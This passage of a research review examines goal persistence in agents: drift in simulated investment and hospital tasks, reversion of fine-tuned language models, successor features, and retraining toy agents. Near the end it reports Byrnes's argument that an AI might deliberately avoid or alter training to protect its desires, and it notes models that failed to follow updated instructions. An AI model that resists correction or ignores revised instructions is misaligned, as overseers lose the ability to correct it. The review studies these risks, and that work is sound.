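ordinary loss + 0.3 × max(0, log(starting ratio) − log(current ratio))

averaged over the examples. Suppose a response starts with a loss of 1.0 under the original task and 1.5 under the similar one, for a ratio of 1.5. Ordinary training might reduce these losses to 0.20 and 0.22. The model now predicts the response very well, but the ratio is only 1.1, so the task hardly matters. The extra term adds a penalty of about 0.09, which the model can remove by making the response less likely under the wrong task.

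On types of task absent from training, this method raised the average success rate from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. With randomly chosen contrasting tasks, Qwen3-8B did only about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the recorded response was already unlikely under an unrelated task.

The method also reduced action persistence in Qwen3-8B. A version for reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-4B's persistence in WebShop at the end of training from 34.8% to 28.4%, still far above the 10.0% measured before training.

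### Returning from a temporary goal

The replacement test measures a single action. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) followed agents over many actions in a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of its portfolio, but the researchers instructed it to maximise profit first, until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to the main goal. The agent had to notice for itself when to switch. The models they tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the design.

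Arike and colleagues compared each agent with a baseline agent that had only the main goal:

drift by action = baseline agent's share of budget invested in low-emission stocks − tested agent's share

drift by inaction = tested agent's final share of holdings in stocks suited to the temporary goal − baseline agent's share

If the baseline agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks and the tested agent puts in 60%, drift by action is 0.2. If the tested agent puts in a larger share than the baseline, drift by action is 0.

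Agents drifted more after spending longer on the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted by action in 240 runs, and drifted only slightly by inaction after up to 64 steps. Drift by inaction, such as failing to sell old stocks, was generally larger than drift by action. An agent that keeps old stocks leaves the results of its earlier actions in place without repeating them, so this isn't strictly action persistence, and an operator who checks only new actions would miss it.

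Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, drift was mostly much lower, so context length can't explain most of it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their own past responses, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

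### Newer models and inherited histories

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests with models from 2025. In one test the agent had to maximise profit while messages from stakeholders urged it to cut emissions. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them continue from the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also drifted. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

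Menon and colleagues also reversed the goals in the temporary-goal test, so that agents had to minimise emissions first and then maximise profit. After 32 steps on the temporary goal, most of the newer models responded to the switch and ended with little drift, though Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude did less well. When the models were given GPT-4o-mini's history instead of their own, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old low-emission ones.

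In a run with its own history, Qwen3-235B named the correct phase and identified two old holdings as candidates for sale. It then kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell, although its instructions were to reallocate earlier investments.

Models recovered better in a second environment, where they ordered a hospital queue and had to put insured patients first. After inheriting a history, only Qwen3-235B failed to recover, along with the standard Gemini model in one of two tests. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler choices made the goal easier to follow. Recovery may also have been easier because patients keep leaving the queue, which leaves less of the old ordering to undo.

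### Reversing the system prompt

In the third kind of test, each model continued its own history. It pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to make emissions the only goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the reasoning version of Claude usually did.

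| Test | Effect of reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash | Effect of reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited drift under pressure | less drift, incomplete recovery | less drift, incomplete recovery |
| Inherited history with a 16-step temporary goal | returned to the main goal | no clear benefit |
| Reversed system prompt | both versions switched | only the reasoning version switched reliably |
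| System prompt against a user's message | no benefit | followed the system prompt more often |

Reasoning sometimes helps an agent follow a new goal but doesn't guarantee that it will. Current models can also vary how much they reason, so a model that treats a familiar step as easy may skip the reasoning that would have revealed that the goal had changed.

Unusually, no message announced the change in the reversal test. After the edit, the record looked as if the agent had ignored its instructions for 15 steps. In one run, the reasoning version of Claude concluded that it had done so and planned to sell all its high-emission stocks. In another run, the standard version ranked stocks by growth and planned to buy more of the fastest-growing ones. This is the clearest action persistence in the fund experiments, but we can't tell whether a plain announcement would have prevented it.

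### Persistence in the weights and in the context

Training can store an old behaviour in a model's weights, where it remains when the model starts a new conversation. Earlier text in a conversation can also make the model continue an old behaviour, without any change to the weights. This second kind of persistence disappears when an operator clears the context, unlike an animal's habit, such as that of an overtrained rat that still presses the lever the next day.

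Persistence that comes from context doesn't require practice. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, models continued a pattern of behaviour that another model had produced. Text can influence a model even if nobody acted on it. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user propose a change and then reject it. Across eight models, accuracy was 8.1 percentage points lower than in conversations without the proposal.

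Other studies point to the agent's own history as a cause. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that models in identical situations imitate their earlier responses more when they see a longer history. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports that research agents favour their own earlier choices whether or not those choices were correct, and proposes making the judgments most vulnerable to this bias separately from the action history. An agent that saves its history as notes and reloads them could carry this persistence into a new session.

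In the courier example, suppose a language model drives the robot and can see a record of 50 trips to the left. The operator announces that deliveries on the left now earn nothing, but doesn't say whether this applies to trips already planned. If the robot goes left again, three tests can help identify the cause.

| Test | Old route stored in the weights | Visible history causes persistence | Announcement is ambiguous |
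|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the record of earlier trips | goes left | goes right | goes right |
| Keep the record but use the model from before fine-tuning | goes right | goes left | goes left |
| Keep the record and the model, but state that the change applies from this trip | goes left | goes left | goes right |

The causes can also combine. Fine-tuning might teach a model to continue the pattern in its history. The courier would then go right if the operator either removed the record or went back to the earlier model. Liu and colleagues' results could reflect this combination. The researchers showed each model the same histories throughout fine-tuning, so the rise in persistence must have come from the changing weights. But they never removed the histories, so the fine-tuned models may have needed them to persist.

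Clearing the history can also remove facts the agent needs, such as what it is carrying. A better control would keep a neutral description of the current situation and remove only the record of how the agent got there.

### Ambiguous instructions and long conversations

Ambiguity explains some of the apparent drift. GPT-5-mini consistently followed the goal in full when Menon and colleagues included the sentence about reallocating earlier investments, but struggled to do so when they left it out. Most other models behaved about the same either way.

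Confusion about whose instructions take priority explains less of why models fail the reversal test. When the system prompt asked for profit and a user's message asked for low emissions, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than most models, but it still failed the reversal test. The Gemini models passed the test even though they usually followed the user.

Long conversations can also lower performance even when the goal doesn't change. Chen and colleagues tested this with 414 tasks. In one, a user asks for the price of four bags, proposes two instead, and then either accepts or rejects the change. The researchers compared these conversations with others that contained only neutral clarifications, and with single messages that stated the final task.

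| How the model received the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Revised task in a single message | 90.9% |
| Original task spread over several turns | 55.4% |
| Same, with neutral clarifications | 51.0% |
| Same, with a change accepted | 49.9% |
| Same, with a change rejected | 47.4% |

Scores on the revised task fell 41 points between the two formats, mostly because the task was spread over several turns. An accepted change lowered scores by only about one point more than a neutral clarification did. Among the errors that appeared only when the user made a change, 31% contained the outdated requirement. The old goal does persist, but it accounts for a small part of the total loss in these tests.

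Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found what looks like a larger effect. The score was 0.469 in conversations with revised or withdrawn requests and 0.734 in conversations of the same length without revisions. But the whole task appeared in the first turn of the control conversations, so part of the gap may come from revealing the task gradually. Another of their comparisons is better evidence that the old conversation itself interferes. A model given the exact final request scored 0.549 when it kept the old conversation and 0.778 when it received the request alone.

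### Models from late 2026

The latest models keep to an unchanged goal very well. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls, and none of the tested configurations drifted from the game they had been asked to make. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the work, while its adherence to the goal stayed at 100%. Most departures served the goal, often because the agent was working on features approved after the plan was written, so it was not simply carrying out a stored plan.

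These builds only test whether an agent keeps its goal. The tests that replace or remove a goal use earlier models, such as the July 2026 version of GPT-5.6-Sol, and Liu and colleagues gave conflicting tasks only to much smaller models. To test newer agents, an experimenter could ask one for a different game halfway through a build. A second agent could receive the same request and the same unfinished files, but no record of the earlier work. If only the first agent kept adding features for the old game, its record of the earlier work would be the likely cause.

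## Whether stored behaviour helps or hinders giving a trained agent a new objective

An operator can give a trained agent a new objective in three ways: by rewriting a language model's instructions, replacing the objective inside a planner, or retraining the network. In the courier example, the operator could send the robot a message, edit its table of what deliveries are worth, or run new training trips with different payments.

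How stored behaviour matters depends on how the agent is given its new objective. Supplying the goal as an input works only if the network has learned to act on goals of that kind. A planner can use a new objective immediately, though an outdated policy prior or value network may still bias its search toward actions that suited the old one. Retraining changes the stored behaviour itself, but starts from what the network has already learned.

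### Combining old policies under a new reward

Stored behaviour helps most when an agent keeps what its old policies lead to separate from what those results are worth. The successor representation does this for places. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to any measurable feature of what happens. They write the reward for each step as

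r = φ · w

where φ lists the features of the step, such as the number of parcels delivered, and w lists what each feature is worth. The successor features of a policy are the totals it can expect after taking action a in state s:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

When the objective changes, the agent keeps ψ and replaces w, which gives the value of every stored policy under the new objective. It then applies generalized policy improvement, which means taking the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies:

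chosen action = the a that maximises the largest of ψ₁(s, a) · w, ψ₂(s, a) · w, …

Suppose the courier robot now passes two junctions on each trip, and rewards are not discounted. At the first junction, turning left delivers 10 parcels and turning right delivers 6 letters. At the second, turning left delivers 2 parcels and turning right delivers 8 letters. The robot has learned one policy for days when only parcels are rewarded (left, left) and another for days when only letters are rewarded (right, right). The operator then announces that each parcel and each letter will earn a reward of 1, so w = (1, 1).

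| First turn | Policy followed afterwards | Parcels | Letters | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | parcel policy | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| left | letter policy | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| right | parcel policy | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| right | letter policy | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The robot goes left. At the second junction it compares 2 with 8 and goes right, for a total of 18. Neither old policy would have earned more than 14, and the robot has done no retraining or search.

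Barreto and colleagues proved that, with accurate predictions, the combined policy does at least as well on the new task as the best stored policy. If each prediction is off by at most ε, the combined policy can be worse than the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). They also proved a limit on how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible one. This limit grows with the distance between the new w and the nearest w for which the agent already has a policy, so an agent with policies for varied objectives has a better guarantee.

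The combined policy can still miss the best route. Suppose a third street at the first junction leads to three depots: one takes 11 parcels, one takes 11 letters, and one takes 10 of each. The parcel policy would choose the first depot and the letter policy the second, so the robot values the street at 11 and never learns that it could earn 20 there. The robot also can't represent an objective that depends on something its features leave out, such as how much noise it makes.

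In Barreto and colleagues' main experiment, an agent crossed four rooms and picked up three kinds of object. The rewards for these objects changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, their method earned more than twice as much as another way of reusing old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary cached learning. In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on four of 12 targets. Practising one target also improved its performance on the others, including the eight it never trained on. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extended the guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly.

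### Agents built to take new rewards

The forward–backward agents that accept any reward function belong to a larger group that researchers call behavioural foundation models. The policy receives the objective as a list of numbers, so changing the objective means changing that input. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes getting the list either from a place the agent should reach or by fitting it to an arbitrary reward function. The fitting is usually a linear regression on samples of the reward, as *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

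The regression can go wrong even when the agent has a suitable policy. Ordinary least squares minimises the average squared error over all states, but the states that matter most to an objective may be rare. If one state in 100 has a reward of 10 and the others have none, a fit that predicts 5 for that state and is right everywhere else has an average squared error of only 0.25. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) identifies poor estimates of high rewards as one reason these agents fail to retrieve the best policy they have.

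Someone also has to supply the reward samples. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) addresses cases where nobody can, so the agent must find the rewards by acting. It proposes that the agent explore by trying its stored policies, then settle on the one that collects the most reward. Stored behaviour still helps here, but the agent needs some experience of the new objective before it can adapt.

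Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention*, show why it is useful to store different kinds of knowledge separately. They gave ten new tasks to an agent trained on 70 simulated control tasks. After moving randomly for a short time in each new task, the agent looked for the old task whose stored knowledge best predicted how things moved, and separately for the one whose knowledge best predicted rewards and values. Before any further training, it outperformed all four comparison methods. The best of those methods reused one old controller as a whole, which also transferred part of the behaviour the new tasks required.

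Reusable options help in the same way. In all these cases, something other than the stored skill selects the goal. Stored behaviour is more of an obstacle when training has built the goal into the network.

### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what remains of an old goal after retraining. Their agents saw pictures of small random mazes, each containing an object with a particular colour and shape. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, using three colours and four shapes. They then retrained eight copies of each agent, each on a different red or black object, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

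After training, Brown and Young put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal, which made 276 pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair. Nothing in training had required the agents to choose consistently between objects. To check whether they did, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent such that

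P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ turns the difference into a probability. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often 89.73% of the time. This average covers about 298 agents, because the researchers had trained more, some of them with an unrewarded second object in the maze. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, even among objects they had never seen.

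Those preferences reflected both stages of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, the colours and shapes of the first goal scored much higher than in similarly trained agents that had never had them as goals. The agents had also learned their second goal. Their reward often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, so an operator who looked only at performance on the new task would have concluded that the retraining had worked.

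Features learned earlier could also block the learning of new ones. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but its preference for crosses ended up much weaker than that of an agent trained only on a red cross. It could already reach the new goal by heading for red things, so it had little reason to learn about the shape. The order of the two goals mattered when they shared a feature, but had no strong effect otherwise.

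### Predicting which old preferences remain

Brown and Young explain these results with a model that tracks ten numbers, w, in place of the network's 4.8 million. An object's value and the chance that the agent reaches it when it is alone in the maze are

value = φ · Sw

P(reach) = exp(value) ÷ (1 + exp(value))

Here φ marks the object's colour and shape. S is a fitted matrix that determines how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how far training on one feature affects another. Training on a goal raises its value to a fixed level, 1/τ, by changing w in proportion to Sᵀφ:

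new w = old w + [(1/τ − φ · S(old w)) ÷ ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

The numerator is the value still missing from the goal. In a simplified case, all features are equally easy to learn, the target value is 1 and everything starts at 0. Each stage then splits the missing value equally between the goal's colour and shape.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
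| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

After the first stage, a red cross is worth 0.5 because it is red. The second stage adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to cross, and leaves the value of diamonds unchanged. The agent then values a red diamond at 1.25 and a red cross at 1, so it slightly prefers its old goal to its new one. Brown and Young's agents learned about crosses more readily than any other feature, so they may not show this exact preference. Psychologists call the same effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

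The researchers compared versions of the model that used different parts of an agent's history. The figures below are average KL divergences between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better.

| What the model uses | Agents left out of the fitting | Two-stage agents, after fitting on one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Both goals, in order | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Both goals, ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
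| The last goal only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Nothing (all outcomes equally likely) | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first goal made the predictions much worse, while ignoring the order of the goals made little difference. To predict what a retrained agent will do in a new situation, an operator therefore needs to know what it was trained on before.

Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training method and one random starting point per agent, and they acknowledge that much longer training might weaken old preferences. The old preferences lasted in the 96 two-stage agents because the old goal never appeared in the second stage, so the agents never learned that it no longer gave a reward. In the model, as long as the agent is drawn to an unrewarded object in the maze, the value of that object's features falls. By the same reasoning, an operator retraining the courier to go right should leave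 the left-hand depot within reach but give no reward there, instead of closing the road to it.

### Networks that become harder to teach

Brown and Young connect their results to earlier findings that networks learn poorly after long training. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a primacy bias in deep reinforcement learning, in which an agent's earliest experience has a disproportionate effect on what it learns later. Later research has examined a broader loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn from new data. Ghada Sokar and colleagues linked this loss to neurons that become dormant during training in 2023, and Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues documented it in continual learning in a 2024 *Nature* paper.

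Earlier training can cause both loss of plasticity and a persistent old goal, but they would look different to an operator. A network that has lost plasticity does badly on the new task however long it trains. Brown and Young's agents mostly learned the new task quickly and showed their old preferences only when the old features reappeared. More training on the new task would not help a network that can't learn, nor would it remove an old preference if the training never includes the old goal.

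### Language models that revert

Fine-tuned language models can return to earlier behaviour when trained further. Jiaming Ji and colleagues, as summarised in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), compare a model to an elastic material. In their account, a model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour because it learns from far more text in pretraining than in fine-tuning. They found that models fine-tuned on more examples of wanted behaviour did better at first, but deteriorated faster when later fine-tuned on unwanted behaviour.

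Training a model back to its earlier behaviour doesn't erase what it learned in between. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned on one behaviour and then trained in the opposite direction until their scores returned to the starting level. These models still assigned a higher probability to the first round's training data than the original model did, and they relearned the first behaviour faster if the first round had been longer. A behavioural test can therefore suggest that an objective is gone even though the model would need little training to take it up again.

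Some behaviour survives later training well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on models whose pretraining text was chosen to encourage good behaviour by AI. Their rate of misaligned answers stayed about the same after further fine-tuning meant to improve their abilities. This is consistent with Ji and colleagues, because the later training didn't discourage the good behaviour, and that behaviour came from pretraining, which is where an elastic model should return. Together the results suggest that behaviour consistent with pretraining will last longer and be harder for an operator to change.

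### Retargeting the search

If retraining leaves old goals behind, an operator might prefer to change the goal inside the network directly. John Wentworth proposed this for advanced AI in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the name "retarget the search". The operator would use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to do three things:

1. Find the network's internal concept for the intended target, such as what the user wants.
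2. Find the general-purpose search process that the network uses to work out how to reach goals.
3. Make that concept the goal of the search.

The proposal assumes that the network has a usable concept of the target and has developed a search process whose goal can be changed without rebuilding the rest. Wentworth acknowledged that either assumption could fail, and that someone would still have to choose the right target. In *The Plan*, a December 2025 update, retargeting the search was still the last step of his approach to alignment.

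In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah argued that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, the learned shortcuts that tell a system what is worth considering. However many plans a network compared, its heuristics would determine which plans it generated. If its goal were changed, it might then choose the best of the plans made for the old goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible, its methods for spotting winning moves would be of little use, and its tables of solved endgames would have to be recomputed.

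Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, is a useful guide to any destination. A general search process could produce such heuristics itself. Wentworth also pointed out that people take on new tasks at work all the time, which suggests that they have a search process that accepts new goals. But he thought that most people spend most of their time acting "out of cache", and that someone whose search was fixed on one target would behave quite unlike an ordinary person.

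The disagreement is partly about how much of a trained agent's ability is specific to its old goal, and there is little direct evidence on this. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) reports an attempt to retarget a small reinforcement learning agent in an open-ended environment. The researcher found reflexes tied to particular goals and could partly redirect them, but found no long-range planning whose goal could be changed. Researchers have also changed the Sokoban agent's plans from outside, which changed its route but not its goal. Neither agent is large enough to show what advanced systems contain, but both show that an operator may be able to change what an agent does next without finding a general-purpose planner to retarget.

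### Updating desires too much or too little

After successfully giving an agent a new goal, designers still have to decide what it should learn from then on. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes (2025) considers a hypothetical AI that learns in two ways, as he thinks people do. One process improves its knowledge of the world, and the other updates its desires so that it comes to want whatever its reward function has rewarded.

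If the second process runs indefinitely, the AI's desires come to match the reward function very closely, including its mistakes. An AI rewarded for positive feedback might learn to force people to give it. Byrnes therefore considers stopping or limiting the updates once the AI has good desires, and counts Wentworth's proposal as one such approach. He thinks the AI could still be very capable, because it can plan with better knowledge without acquiring new desires. Learning habits does require new desires, since habits store the results of planning, but an operator could keep those updates weak enough that they never outweigh the main goal.

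Updating an AI's desires too little is also dangerous, because they then depend on what it happened to learn first, as the preferences of Brown and Young's agents did. Byrnes is more worried that concepts such as "human flourishing" will shift as the AI learns about new technologies and situations. A person can keep consulting their own moral reactions in a strange case, but an AI with fixed desires and no such reactions might extend the concept in ways that people would find badly wrong. One commenter doubted this, because current models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes offers no general solution but notes that updates can be selective. He suggests that people learn compassion mainly when others are present and don't unlearn it when they are alone.

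### Why people keep their goals

People also persist with goals, and psychologists have often treated this as a bias. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that persistence has three uses. It saves effort, because someone who has decided to make lasagne for dinner can plan the shopping without reconsidering every other recipe. It protects a decision from passing temptations, such as a takeaway on the way home. It motivates people when the reason for a goal is too distant or abstract to guide each step. For example, someone may join a football match for exercise and company but focus on scoring while they play.

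This kind of persistence differs from habit because it doesn't require practice. In one study that Holton and colleagues review, adults and children who had chosen a goal but not yet invested anything in it tended to stick with it after learning how much it would take to reach. Like the habitual goal selection that Cushman and Morris described, this persistence can leave people flexible about how they reach the goal.

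In an experiment by Holton and colleagues, participants made gradual progress toward a chosen goal while the values of that goal and its alternatives changed. They kept responding to drops in their own goal's value, but increasingly ignored improvements in the alternatives. Holton and colleagues suggest that people compare their current goal with a stored standard, such as the progress they expected, which takes less effort than re-evaluating every option. A courier that worked this way would soon leave a left-hand route that no longer gave a reward, but might never notice that the right-hand route now gave a reward of 20.

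### Keeping restraints and accepting corrections

Stubborn goals can also be protective in AI safety, because operators want an agent to keep some behaviour whatever it is told later. If the courier has learned never to drive through a crowd, it should keep to this even when a forged message offers a large payment for doing so, and after routine fine-tuning on a new delivery area. An agent that adopted every new objective completely would be easy for an attacker to misuse.

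But operators also need to correct objectives that they specified badly, that the agent learned wrongly, or that they no longer want. In these cases persistence is a hazard, and the same mechanism can cause it. Nothing in Brown and Young's model makes a good preference last longer than a bad one. Likewise, a trained model that reverts to its pretrained behaviour does so whether the later training was a correction or an attack.

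Byrnes describes a more serious form of resistance, in which an agent deliberately prevents changes to its desires. People do this when they avoid cigarettes so as not to become addicted. An AI that understood its own training could avoid situations that would change what it wants, or alter its own learning process. This would preserve bad desires as well as good ones. Byrnes expects this behaviour by default in an AI that cares about the distant future, because changing its desires would make it less likely to achieve its current goals. He doesn't think it is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want. Action persistence doesn't require this foresight, and an operator can often reduce it by changing the training data, but an agent that deliberately protected its goals might work around the new data.

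Safety therefore depends on what persists when the objective changes and on who can change it, and an agent's design can treat restraints and tasks differently. With successor features, for example, the courier robot could have a third feature that counts trips through crowds, with a large negative weight that only a few authorised people can change. Ordinary operators would set the weights for parcels and letters. The robot could then switch between delivery tasks immediately and keep the restraint under every new objective. This protection would fail if the robot re-estimated all its weights by regression on samples of the new reward and none came from a crowded street, because the samples would contain no evidence that driving through a crowd was bad.
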